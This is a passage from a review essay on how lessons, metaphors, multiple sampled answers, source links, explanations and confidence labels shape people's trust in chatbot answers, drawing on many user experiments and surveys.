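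Other large trials measure different outcomes. Keskar et al. (2026), in *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, are training students to write better prompts, and their outcomes include prompt quality and performance on a closed-book exam.

### Which part of a lesson works

Every lesson with a measured effect combined several ingredients, or taught something other than the mechanism.

| Lesson | Mechanism | Limits | Practice or checking | What researchers measured |
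|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before puzzles | Yes | A general list | Tips only | Acceptance of right and wrong answers |
| Health animation | Basic facts | By kind of question | No | Intention to ask |
| School workshop | Yes | Yes | Judging answers and revising prompts | Prompts, follow-up questions, scores |
| Role-play tutorial | Yes, by experience | Some, with persuasion tactics | Only in the role of the model | Giving in to persuasion |
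| Written reflection | No | No | Questions before each final answer | Acceptance of wrong answers |

Nobody has varied the parts of these lessons one at a time, though doing so wouldn't be very expensive. Researchers could give a quarter of the participants a lesson on the mechanism, a quarter practice in checking, a quarter both, and a quarter neither. With 500 participants, they could detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations from either the lesson or the practice, because each comparison would be between 250 people who had it and 250 who didn't. Testing whether the two reinforce each other by that amount would take about 2,000 people, because it means comparing one difference with another.

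So far, explaining how chatbots work is the part of these lessons with the least evidence of benefit. The Estonian pupils said they understood ChatGPT better, but they still accepted about half of the wrong answers. That may be partly because of what the test covered. Understanding sampling helps a user most with invented references, exact quotations and obscure facts, and helps little with finding a faulty step in a logic puzzle. None of these experiments had people judge a reference that a chatbot had made up, so teaching the mechanism remains untested where the case for it is strongest.

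General warnings about limits probably add little either, since most people have heard them. Specific warnings look more useful, and the Australian trial is the best evidence that people can learn to be careful with some questions while still using a chatbot for the rest. The evidence for practice is weaker because Clerc and colleagues couldn't randomise, but theirs is the only lesson that led learners to question a chatbot more and produce slightly better work. Habits of checking may matter most, because a user who doubts an answer still has to find out whether it is right. The pupils who rejected ChatGPT's wrong answers and then chose another wrong one couldn't do this. If a teacher has two hours, the evidence supports spending most of them on judging real answers and a few minutes on how chatbots work, to explain which answers to check first.

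## Which description of a chatbot makes people more careful?

Most people will never take a lesson on chatbots, but nearly everyone hears them compared with something. Companies sell them as assistants, copilots and companions, and critics call them autocomplete or parrots. A comparison works like a short lesson, because people use what they know about the familiar thing to predict the unfamiliar one. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who read about crime as a virus infecting a city favoured rehabilitation over punishment more than people who read about it as a beast. People might likewise treat a chatbot they think of as a library differently from one they think of as a friend, especially when it gives a wrong answer.

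### What each picture leads a user to expect

The common pictures of a chatbot have clearly different implications when it gives a wrong answer, when somebody asks it the same question twice, and when it cites a source. The table lists what each picture implies if a person takes it seriously. Nobody has surveyed users on all of these implications.

| Picture | If an answer is wrong | If somebody asks twice | If the answer cites a source |
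|---|---|---|---|
| Database | A stored record is wrong, and somebody can correct it | The same answer both times | The record came from that source |
| Search engine | The chatbot found a bad page | Much the same answer, unless the web has changed | The page exists and supports the answer |
| Next-word predictor | The likely words happened to be false | The answer may change | The chatbot may have composed the reference too |
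| Tool | The user worked it badly and should rephrase | The same input gives the same output | No clear expectation |
| Companion | It made an honest mistake, or it lied | The same opinion, unless it has changed its mind | A friend has read this and recommends it |
| Fallible expert | The question lay outside its specialty | The same answer, and a change would be a sign of doubt | The expert knows the work but may misremember a detail |

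Describing a chatbot as a database or search engine misleads people most about sources, because it implies that the answer came from the work it cites. People seem ready to believe this. *Lighthouse* (2026), which describes a chatbot for exploring civil rights archives, mentions earlier work in which citations raised trust even when they were random. Official guidance can also make a chatbot sound like a lookup tool. Lin points to policies from the academic publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which warn authors that a model may reproduce large parts of other texts. This does happen, but Lin argues that emphasizing it suggests a lookup table and distracts from the more common problem of paraphrasing without credit.

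Calling a chatbot a tool implies that its mistakes are the user's fault, since a wrong total on a calculator usually means that somebody pressed the wrong key. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of how software companies promote AI features, finds a similar implication in the word "assistant" and in product names like Copilot. An assistant needs a correct briefing, so a poor answer becomes the user's responsibility. Rewording a vague question often helps, but it won't help with a fact the model never learned, and a user who keeps rephrasing may only be generating answers until one looks right.

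Picturing a chatbot as a companion encourages people to judge its answers as they would judge a person. In *Metaphors as Scaffolds* (2026), a study of privacy design for young people, participants imagined a personal assistant modelled on Dobby, the loyal house-elf from *Harry Potter*. They often came to trust him within minutes, and one promoted him from maid to roommate. One pupil in *Metaphorical perceptions of secondary school students* compared generative AI to a helpful friend because its answers are "friendly and accurate". Someone who thinks this way will look for sincerity, but a model's text can sound sincere whether or not the answer is true.

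People who see a chatbot as a companion may still see it as a machine. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), users who turned to AI for emotional support felt they were chatting with a friend while knowing they were using an information-processing system. Some described the AI as objective and unbiased. Users could therefore believe that the same chatbot is both as caring as a friend and as impartial as a machine, which is worse than believing only one of these.

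A few of the Americans whom Cheng and colleagues surveyed described AI as a fallible expert on their own. One compared it to an uncle who is right half the time because he talks a lot without understanding the context. This description leads people to expect errors while still using the answers, but it misleads them about what the errors look like. Human experts tend to hesitate when they reach the limits of their knowledge and seldom invent a book, so a user who relies on hesitation as a warning will accept a fluent, detailed fabrication.

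Only the next-word picture fits all three situations, at least when web search is off. But it doesn't tell people how often the likely words are true, and it is hard to learn. Lincroft and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared interactive tutorials on four topics with static pages and with no tutorial. The interactive versions improved understanding of three topics. The fourth was language models, and its tutorial let learners hide a word in a sentence and see which words a model would put there. Scores on that topic fell in every group, including the one without a tutorial, so the tutorial probably didn't cause the drop, but it didn't prevent it either.

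Lin's collection of slogans includes one by the writer Ted Chiang, who called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is a compressed image file that has lost some fine detail. The comparison explains why common facts survive in a model's weights while exact quotations blur, but it leaves out sampling, because a JPEG looks the same every time somebody opens it. A better comparison might be a fluent writer working from memory, sometimes with a few pages open on the desk. Such a writer words things differently each time, garbles some references and occasionally misreads a page. This fits the earlier account of sampling and retrieval, except that people usually notice when they can't remember something. Nobody has tested whether the writer comparison makes people more careful.

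### Warm words, competent words and trust

In each of twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked about 1,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like". They analysed 11,790 answers. The most common comparisons were with a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%) and an assistant (8%). Another 5% named a library or an encyclopedia, and 2% a friend. About 14% therefore compared AI to something used to look things up, far fewer than the 45% who picked the database from the Searchlight Institute's list. The question was about AI in general and offered no options, which may explain the gap.

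Over the period, people compared chatbots less often with search engines and computers and more often with friends, teachers and assistants. The researchers also used software to score how human-like, warm and competent each metaphor was. Scores for human-likeness rose by 34% and for warmth by 41%, while scores for competence fell by 8%.

These scores were associated with trust. People's demographics and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in how much they trusted it. Adding the type of metaphor raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. When the scores were left out of the analysis, "library", "friend", "assistant" and "teacher" were also associated with higher trust. The "library" result gives some support to Punya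 Mishra's suspicion that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers trust them more. But people who already like AI may also choose flattering comparisons, and the survey can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Experiments can compare descriptions of a chatbot by giving different people different descriptions of the same system. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) did this before ChatGPT existed, in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, using metaphors for a conversational agent that ranged from a toddler to an experienced butler. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier research found people prefer agents whose metaphors promise less competence. A modest description may therefore make people like a chatbot more without making them check it more carefully.

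A description that only raises or lowers people's trust in a chatbot doesn't make them more careful, because it replaces one kind of mistake with another. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped people's decisions with an AI assistant by how much they trusted it at the time. Over-reliance rose with trust (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task), and under-reliance fell with it (−0.74 to −0.90). In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people who looked up information with a chatbot, trust likewise made their answers more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

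*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in people who had to approve or reject something after consulting a chatbot. Only trust in the chatbot's competence predicted how much people relied on it, and the evidence for that was fairly weak (p = .040). If this result holds up, a chatbot described as an expert is more likely to cause over-reliance than one described as a friend.

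### Three videos about the same technology

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, by Allison Chen, Sunnie Kim and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, is the closest experimental test of how descriptions of chatbots affect people. They made three videos, each under five minutes, with the same narrator, a shared structure and a similar account of how models learn from text. The machine video explained next-word prediction and sampling, using the example "My favorite summer activity is going to the", which could continue with "beach", "waterpark" or "mountains". The tool video listed uses and gave advice on writing prompts. The companion video compared talking to a language model with talking to a close friend who truly cares, and showed the model as a robot, while the other two showed it as a box.

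The scripts overlap on sampling, because the tool video also mentioned randomness to explain why a model suggests new hobbies when the user asks again. None of the videos gave an example of a false answer, and none said that a chatbot doesn't look up its answers. The machine video explained the mechanism but left viewers to work out the consequences.

In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They then rated from 1 to 7 to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The companion group's average rating was 2.76, compared with 2.40 for the other three groups. The difference came from emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47). Almost nobody in any group thought a language model could feel tired or have other bodily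 experiences.

Trust showed the opposite pattern. The companion group agreed least with the statement "I trust the results from LLMs", at 4.31 out of 7, and the tool group agreed most, at 4.77. The machine group and the group without a video were in between. People can evidently attribute more of a mind to a chatbot and still trust its output less. In the survey by Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, people who compared AI to a friend trusted it more. But they chose their own metaphor, so they may have picked it because they already trusted AI.

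The machine video didn't make people suspicious. Those who watched it felt more positive about language models than those who watched nothing (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident of getting a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). By contrast, the Estonian pupils rejected more good advice after reading about next-word prediction, but their text also included a warning and examples of mistakes, which may have caused the rejections.

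Chen and colleagues gave only the machine group their quiz on how a model selects words and generates text. It also covered the name of the mechanism that handles context ("attention") and whether models need a lot of data. The quiz therefore can't show whether the video changed anyone's belief that models look up answers, or how common that belief was in the other groups.

### Testing the videos on wrong answers

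The second study, in August 2025, tested the behaviour of 604 Americans who used chatbots no more than twice a week. Each answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious language model called Theta. Every question had two options, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to get from the mouth to the stomach. Theta's answers were texts of about 100 words that GPT-4o had generated in advance. Half were right and half were wrong, and half of each kind contradicted themselves. One text gave the correct 7 seconds and then mentioned in passing that food stays in the oesophagus for around 30. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for contradictions that a careful reader would catch and a skimming reader would miss.

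The videos made no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The share was 75.8% without a video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 76.6% after the companion video. The companion video strengthened people's belief that chatbots have mental capacities, as it had nine months earlier, but it didn't change how much they relied on the answers.

People noticed contradictions but not errors. They agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the contradictory ones. They agreed with 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones, though that gap could be chance (p = .056). When Theta was wrong, they were also more confident (5.10 out of 7 against 4.82), took less time (63 seconds against 71) and less often wanted to ask a follow-up question (29% against 34%). Chen and colleagues suspect that the wrong answers often matched what people already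 believed. Participants gave the correct answer 67% of the time when Theta was right and 25% of the time when it was wrong, an average of about 46%, which is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

Only the machine group showed a sign of extra care, agreeing with 57% of the contradictory answers. If all four groups count equally, the other three must have averaged about 64%. A contradiction cut the odds of agreement by about 65% in the group without a video and by about 81% in the machine group. This difference is unlikely to be chance (p = .004), but it is one result from one experiment.

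For answers without a contradiction, the machine group showed no extra care. It agreed with 87% of them, slightly more than the average of 85%, and half of those answers were wrong. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of the videos helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because they had chosen questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to.

### Faults that show and faults that don't

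Readers can notice a contradiction by reading the whole answer, but they can't notice a wrong date in a coherent paragraph unless they know the right one, which no description of a chatbot supplies. Learning that a model picks likely words may well make people read more critically, since text produced that way has no author who would notice that two of its sentences conflict, but it doesn't help them decide which of two fluent answers is true.

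Even noticing the contradictions didn't help people much in this experiment, because half of the contradictory answers were right. If the machine group rejected seven more of every 100 contradictory answers than the other groups did, and those extra rejections were split evenly between right and wrong answers, it would have avoided about 3.5 wrong answers and lost about 3.5 right ones.

In ordinary use, a contradiction is probably a better sign of error, but it is also much rarer. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. Ten of the wrong answers contradict themselves, and the other 90 look as good as the right ones. If people rejected seven more of every 100 contradictory answers, they would catch less than one additional wrong answer.

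Knowing that answers are samples should help users find some errors they would otherwise miss. It gives them a reason to ask an obscure question three times in separate conversations, much as the Estonian lesson advised. If they get three different dates for one event, at least two are wrong. Of the descriptions in the table above, only the next-word one accounts for such changes without a special explanation. The method doesn't catch every error. Participants in the second study couldn't try it because they saw one fixed text per question, so the experiment couldn't detect the most practical benefit that understanding sampling might bring.

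The study also never compared an explanation of the mechanism with the belief that most needs correcting, which is that chatbots look up their answers. The comparison groups watched a video about tools, a video about companions or no video, and nobody asked them how they thought Theta found its answers. The group without a video comes closest to representing the lookup belief. If its members resembled the people Searchlight polled that same month, about 45% of them leaned towards the database explanation. Yet they agreed with Theta no more often than the machine group did. The lookup belief may matter little for such questions, or a video that never mentions it may leave it in place.

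To find out, researchers would have to ask people what they think a chatbot does, then show some of them a video that refutes the lookup theory. The test should include invented references, where the lookup theory seems, from the table, to do the most harm.

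## Can the product itself show people that its answers are sampled?

A company could have its chatbot run the same prompt several times and display the answers side by side. Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, could show three. Users would then see the variation without having to ask again or be taught about probability.

### Several answers to one question

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) describes an early test with 19 people at Harvard University, nearly all graduate students. Each person saw three displays of GPT-4 answers to one question: a single answer, ten answers, and ten answers with matching sentences highlighted in the same colour. After each display they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust in the system and how human-like it seemed. The number of answers made no statistically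 significant difference to any of these, though with 19 people only a large effect would have shown up.

In interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from what they saw. One person, faced with conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, decided that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another thought that varied answers about who invented the light bulb showed how much the model knew. Others found variation human-like, since a person asked ten times would also word things differently. A participant who received the same answer about Jupiter's density ten times suspected that the model was "drawing from a reliable source or database", so for this person a display meant to reveal sampling supported the idea that the model looks answers up.

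The ten answers to the logic puzzle also show the danger of counting votes. The puzzle asks which of three girls has an elder brother. The right answer is Clarissa, and it can't be Keira because she is the oldest in her family. Eight of the ten answers open by naming Keira, although two of those eight end up with Clarissa. A user who went by the opening sentences would have chosen the wrong girl by eight votes to two.

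Comparing long answers is also hard. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) watched five people check a model's claims by generating several texts on the same subject. One of them would trust the model if the first three texts agreed, and found comparing more than three too difficult. The researchers then built a tool that splits an answer into separate claims and shows which other samples support or contradict each one. Ten people tried it, too few to establish whether it made them more accurate.

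In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) ran a larger experiment with 252 British and American adults. They asked which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, and gave each person one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. People who received conflicting passages rated the AI's ability 0.16 standard deviations lower and scored 0.13 standard deviations higher on questions about the content. The gain in scores appeared among people who read two passages, but not among those who read three.

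Lee and colleagues also recorded who changed their minds. When all the passages contradicted a person's first answer, 36 of the 38 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, but 18 of the 19 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. When two of three passages contradicted the first answer and the third supported it, 27 of 38 switched to the right answer and 11 of 16 to the wrong one. Disagreement between passages made people stick to their first answer more often, to about the same extent whether it was right or wrong. The groups are small, but people seem to have relied less on the passages rather than become better at judging them.

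Seeing the AI contradict itself also did not make everyone drop the idea of stored answers. Some participants in the experiment said that the assistant could "get confused", and others that it "is programmed with a database or information". Chi would expect people who lack the idea of a random process to explain the contradiction away like this.

### Agreement measures stability, not truth

If a model gives a particular answer to a question with probability p, the probability that n independent samples all give that answer is pⁿ.

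| Probability of the answer | 3 of 3 samples | 5 of 5 samples | 10 of 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 34% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 77% | 60% |

When a display shows five sampled answers, all five will be the same wrong answer 17% of the time if that answer has a probability of 0.7, and 77% of the time if it has a probability of 0.95. The percentages are the same for right answers, because they depend only on the answer's probability.

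Agreement between samples is still useful evidence up to a point. In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions. On 80 of them it gives the right answer with a probability of 0.95. On 10 it gives the same wrong answer with a probability of 0.95, perhaps because its training text often repeats a myth, and other wrong answers the rest of the time. On the last 10 it gives a different wrong answer almost every time. A user who asks each question once gets about 24 wrong answers. A user who accepts an answer only if five samples agree on it will accept about 62 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so about one accepted answer in nine is wrong.

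Asking for twenty samples doesn't improve on that. About 29 right answers and 4 wrong ones pass the test, which is still one wrong answer in nine, and the user has rejected most of the right answers. Repetition removes only the errors that vary between samples, however many samples the user takes.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common the stable errors are. They tested open-weight Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on science and trivia questions. Whenever a model answered wrongly, they sampled 15 more answers and called the error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

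Researchers also tested a method that flags an answer as suspect when samples disagree. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the method picked out the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the error varied between samples. When the model repeated the same error, the method succeeded 36% to 54% of the time, no better than chance. The tests used open models from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 decline to answer more often. But if the pattern holds, showing several answers will reveal a smaller share of a model's errors as models improve.

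A second model is a better check than a second sample. Of the questions on which one Qwen model consistently made the same error, a larger Llama model consistently repeated that error on only 9.6%. But in the survey of 1,000 American chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, comparing the answers of several chatbots was one of the least common ways to check an answer.

Web search can also make samples agree on a mistake, because the software may add the same inaccurate page to the prompt each time. Five answers based on one page provide no more evidence than one answer.

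### Sources beside the answer

Links let people check a claim outside the model. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared links with explanations, the supporting details that chatbots usually add to an answer. Its 308 American participants each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from Theta, the fictitious model also used in the video experiment. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

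| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Three sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The first difference is negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's false answers often looked more plausible than its true ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources were a more useful cue because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

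Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a source may have been more careful to begin with.

The links in this experiment were better than many real ones. They all led to existing, relevant and mostly accurate pages, whereas the pages cited in Onweller's audit often failed to support the claim. Participants also told Kim and colleagues that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. Research summarised in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) found that people tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones, and lose that trust when they check. Links therefore help people who open them but may mislead those who only notice that they are there.

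Many chatbot answers sound sourced but give no link. Biswas and Lin (2026, *Signals, Evidence, and Context*) analysed 368,644 exchanges, drawn from two public chat collections, in which a user had replied to a checkable claim. The chatbot's answer invoked research, reports, experts or another authority in 31.9% of them and contained a web address in 1.33%. In a small check, the software that detected these appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time, but correcting for that would still leave about 16 appeals for every link. The records also lack some sources that users would have seen on screen. A phrase like "according to research" suggests retrieval whether or not any took place, so the wording of answers may itself encourage people to believe that chatbots look answers up.

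Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of these exchanges. But Biswas and Lin count a question such as "Are you sure?" as checking, and the model samples its reply to that question too.

### Explanations that persuade

A chatbot's explanation of its answer is usually more sampled text that supports the answer, even though it looks like an account of how the chatbot reached it. When Kim and colleagues' explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, agreement with those answers fell from 83.3% to 69.7%. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so noticing one helped people spot wrong answers in this experiment. Chen and colleagues later put contradictions into right and wrong answers equally, which removed that advantage.

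Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested several kinds of explanation on people who couldn't easily check the answers. High-school graduates judged whether eight answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, or a summary of the trace. Two other groups read an explanation that a second model had written afterwards, either defending the answer or arguing both for and against it.

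| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the reasoning trace judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, the same share as people who read arguments for and against. The trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. These figures don't quite support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though those arguments did produce the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. People who saw only the bare answer scored 53.8%. With just 25 people in each group, a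 gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, even if every judgement were independent, so the experiment justifies little more than running a larger one.

Its questionnaire contains a firmer result about mental models. Asked whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, people said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations and 56.5% of the reasoning traces. The one-sided explanations came from a different model, which had only the finished answer to defend, so people most often said they were helped by the text that had the least to do with how the answer was produced. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, also found that written reasoning increased over-reliance, while highlighting within the text made no significant difference.

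Kim and colleagues' participants rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 out of 7 when they saw only an explanation and 3.90 when they saw only sources, although the sources led to fewer mistakes. A company that designed its chatbot according to user ratings would therefore choose explanations over sources.

### Words and labels for uncertainty

The product could also state how likely an answer is to be right. This works only if the stated confidence matches the answer's actual chance of being right and people read it correctly. Researchers measure how well the two match with calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the stated confidence is 80% for a set of answers and 60% of them are right, the error for that set is 20 points.

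In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared the calibration of models' internal confidence with the calibration of people's confidence after reading the models' usual explanations. People were much less well calibrated, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The gap narrowed when the wording of the explanations matched the model's internal confidence. Some of the information users need is therefore available inside the model but missing from its fluent default explanations. Self-consistent errors limit this method too, since a model can be highly confident of a false answer.

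It is less clear whether people understand such signals. *When Should I Trust This?* reports interviews in which eight people saw labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as the share that came from the cited source. The labels are meant to tell people when to check an answer, but one person said that if the chatbot was very confident, "you double-checked, you verified", so there was no need to check again.

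The same researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug gave five times the correct starting dose. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had one of five indicators showing confidence, sources or both. People rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was right.

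The designs made little difference, and what the label said mattered more. The researchers had put high- and low-confidence labels on right and wrong answers alike. People rated the accuracy of answers labelled high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those labelled low confidence at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the label influenced people's judgement as much as the truth did, whether or not the label was accurate. After the researchers revealed which answers were right, differences between the designs disappeared, although trust fell somewhat further among people who had seen a high-confidence label. The experiment measured impressions of a single screenshot, so it can't show whether labels change what people accept.

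*When Should I Trust This?* cites an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people reject more correct answers. In the chats that Biswas and Lin studied, users were slightly more likely to ask for support, relative to simply carrying on, after an answer that expressed uncertainty (a ratio of 1.10). In technical conversations the ratio was about the same (1.08), but users were less likely to dispute such answers (0.86).

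### A cue at every answer or one lesson

A cue has an advantage over a lesson because it can change from one answer to the next. The Estonian lesson lowered pupils' acceptance of wrong advice by 7 points and of right advice by 18. The sources in Kim and colleagues' experiment lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The participants and questions differed, so only the directions of these changes can be compared, but a general warning can't lower agreement with wrong answers and raise it with right ones at the same time. The machine video did make people more selective, but only towards answers that contradicted themselves.

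However, a cue is only as good as the company's measurement of its own errors, and users need to know how to interpret it. Someone who thinks that five matching answers come from a database will misread a multiple-answer display, and someone who thinks "85%" means "verified" will misread a label. In *The Decision to Verify*, everyone had access to fact-checking tools, yet some participants always used them and others never saw any need to. People who knew more about chatbots did better when the chatbot was wrong. The study measured that knowledge but didn't teach it, so other advantages those people had may explain the difference. Still, a cue and a short lesson on how to read it may well work better together than either does alone.

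Hardly anything is known about whether what people learn from a cue lasts after the cue is gone. The typical session in Lee and colleagues' experiment lasted under seven minutes, and none of the experiments on sources, explanations or labels tested people later without the cue. Half of Swoopes and colleagues' participants saw ten answers first and a single answer afterwards, which could have revealed a lasting effect if the sample had been much larger.

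Participants in Kim and colleagues' study saw answers with and without sources in the same session. Afterwards, 29 of them wrote that they had rejected answers because no sources were given, and one called the lack of links "a red flag". Within about 15 minutes, they had learned to expect a cue and to treat its absence as a warning. This suggests that the habit could protect them when they move to a chatbot without links. If a label appeared only on doubtful answers, relying on the cue would do harm, because people would take every unlabelled answer as approved, including those from products that never use labels.

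Researchers could test this with three groups over two weeks. One would use a chatbot that shows three answers to every factual question, the second would use an ordinary chatbot, and the third would use an ordinary chatbot and get a five-minute lesson. Everyone would then use the ordinary chatbot. Researchers would ask them to predict how much ten answers to a new kind of question, such as a request for an obscure court case, would vary. They would also record whether people asked again or opened a source before accepting an answer. If the first group asked again more often than the second but predicted no better, they would have learned the habit of asking again without understanding that answers are sampled. That habit might be enough to catch invented references, which often change from one sample to the next, but it would not catch errors that a model repeats every time.

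## Why do people who know the risks still trust the answers?

A link or a label helps only people who act on it, and many users who know that chatbots invent things carry on as before. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports a survey of 192 adults, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of the respondents, 82% had heard of hallucinations and 68% had encountered one. Asked how this had affected their trust, 49% said it had not changed, 20% said it had fallen a little and 31% said it had fallen a lot. Some of the last group lost their trust during the survey, when they saw the researchers' example.

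People whose trust doesn't change despite knowing the risks may be careless, or they may reasonably judge that the errors don't matter much. One participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but gave a figure of 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. About one in nine participants described adjusting their trust this way.

### People who rate themselves highly

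Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, tested how well people judge their own work with a chatbot. They gave Americans 20 logic problems from the law school admission test and access to ChatGPT (running GPT-4o). Participants had to send ChatGPT at least one message per problem, and at the end they estimated how many problems they had got right. A second experiment added a group without AI and promised a bonus for accurate estimates.

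| | Actual score (out of 20) | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, with ChatGPT (246 people) | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Second experiment, with ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Second experiment, without AI (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

ChatGPT improved people's scores but barely changed their overconfidence. People without AI overestimated their scores just as much, so the chatbot can't be the whole cause.

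The result that made the news concerns AI literacy, the knowledge and skills needed to use and judge AI. Fernandes and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire on which people rate their own abilities. People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21 in the first experiment and 0.20 in the second), but they didn't score any better. In the second experiment they were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but in the first that link was weak enough to be chance.

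Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, said in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That claim is stronger than the data support. Based on the published figures, overestimates varied between people with a standard deviation of about 3.8 questions, so a person one standard deviation higher on self-rated understanding overestimated by only about 0.8 of a question more. People who rate their technical understanding highly may also rate their logic highly, with or without a chatbot, and the study can't test this because the group without AI never filled in the literacy questionnaire.

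### People who score highly on a test

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found in study after study that people who scored lower on multiple-choice tests of AI knowledge, with 25 or 17 questions, were keener to use AI. Among 234 American undergraduates, each extra correct answer went with a drop of 0.05 points, or half a point for every ten, on a five-point scale that ran from not using AI for an assignment to handing in its text unchanged. Few people expect this. When Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurer which customers they would target with AI products, all of them chose the more AI-literate ones.

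According to Tully and colleagues, AI seems more magical to people who know less about it. They are more awed when it does something that seems to need a human mind, such as judging whether a joke is funny, and that awe makes them want to use it. For tasks that don't seem distinctly human, such as computation, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it. They also rated AI as more capable in general, so their reluctance to use it for humanlike tasks didn't come from a low opinion of the technology. That reluctance also doesn't show that they would catch a wrong answer.

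Self-rating and testing can give opposite results in the very same people. Suppose that a person's rating of their AI literacy is the sum of what they know, K, and their general self-confidence, C, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that overestimation equals C minus K, because confident people overestimate more and knowledgeable people less. Then

correlation of self-rating with overestimation = (var C − var K) / (var C + var K)

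where "var" is the variance, a measure of how much people differ. If people differ one and a half times as much in confidence as in knowledge, the correlation is 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.20, about what Fernandes and colleagues found. A test that measured only K would give a correlation of −0.63. Real data contain other influences that would weaken both numbers, but the signs could still differ. In this example, knowledge protects people and the questionnaire makes it look harmful.

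Some evidence supports this reading. In the French school workshop, Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. The workshop also changed their behaviour much more than their ratings. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites a 1999 experiment, unrelated to AI, in which the weakest quarter of students placed themselves, on average, at the 62nd percentile.

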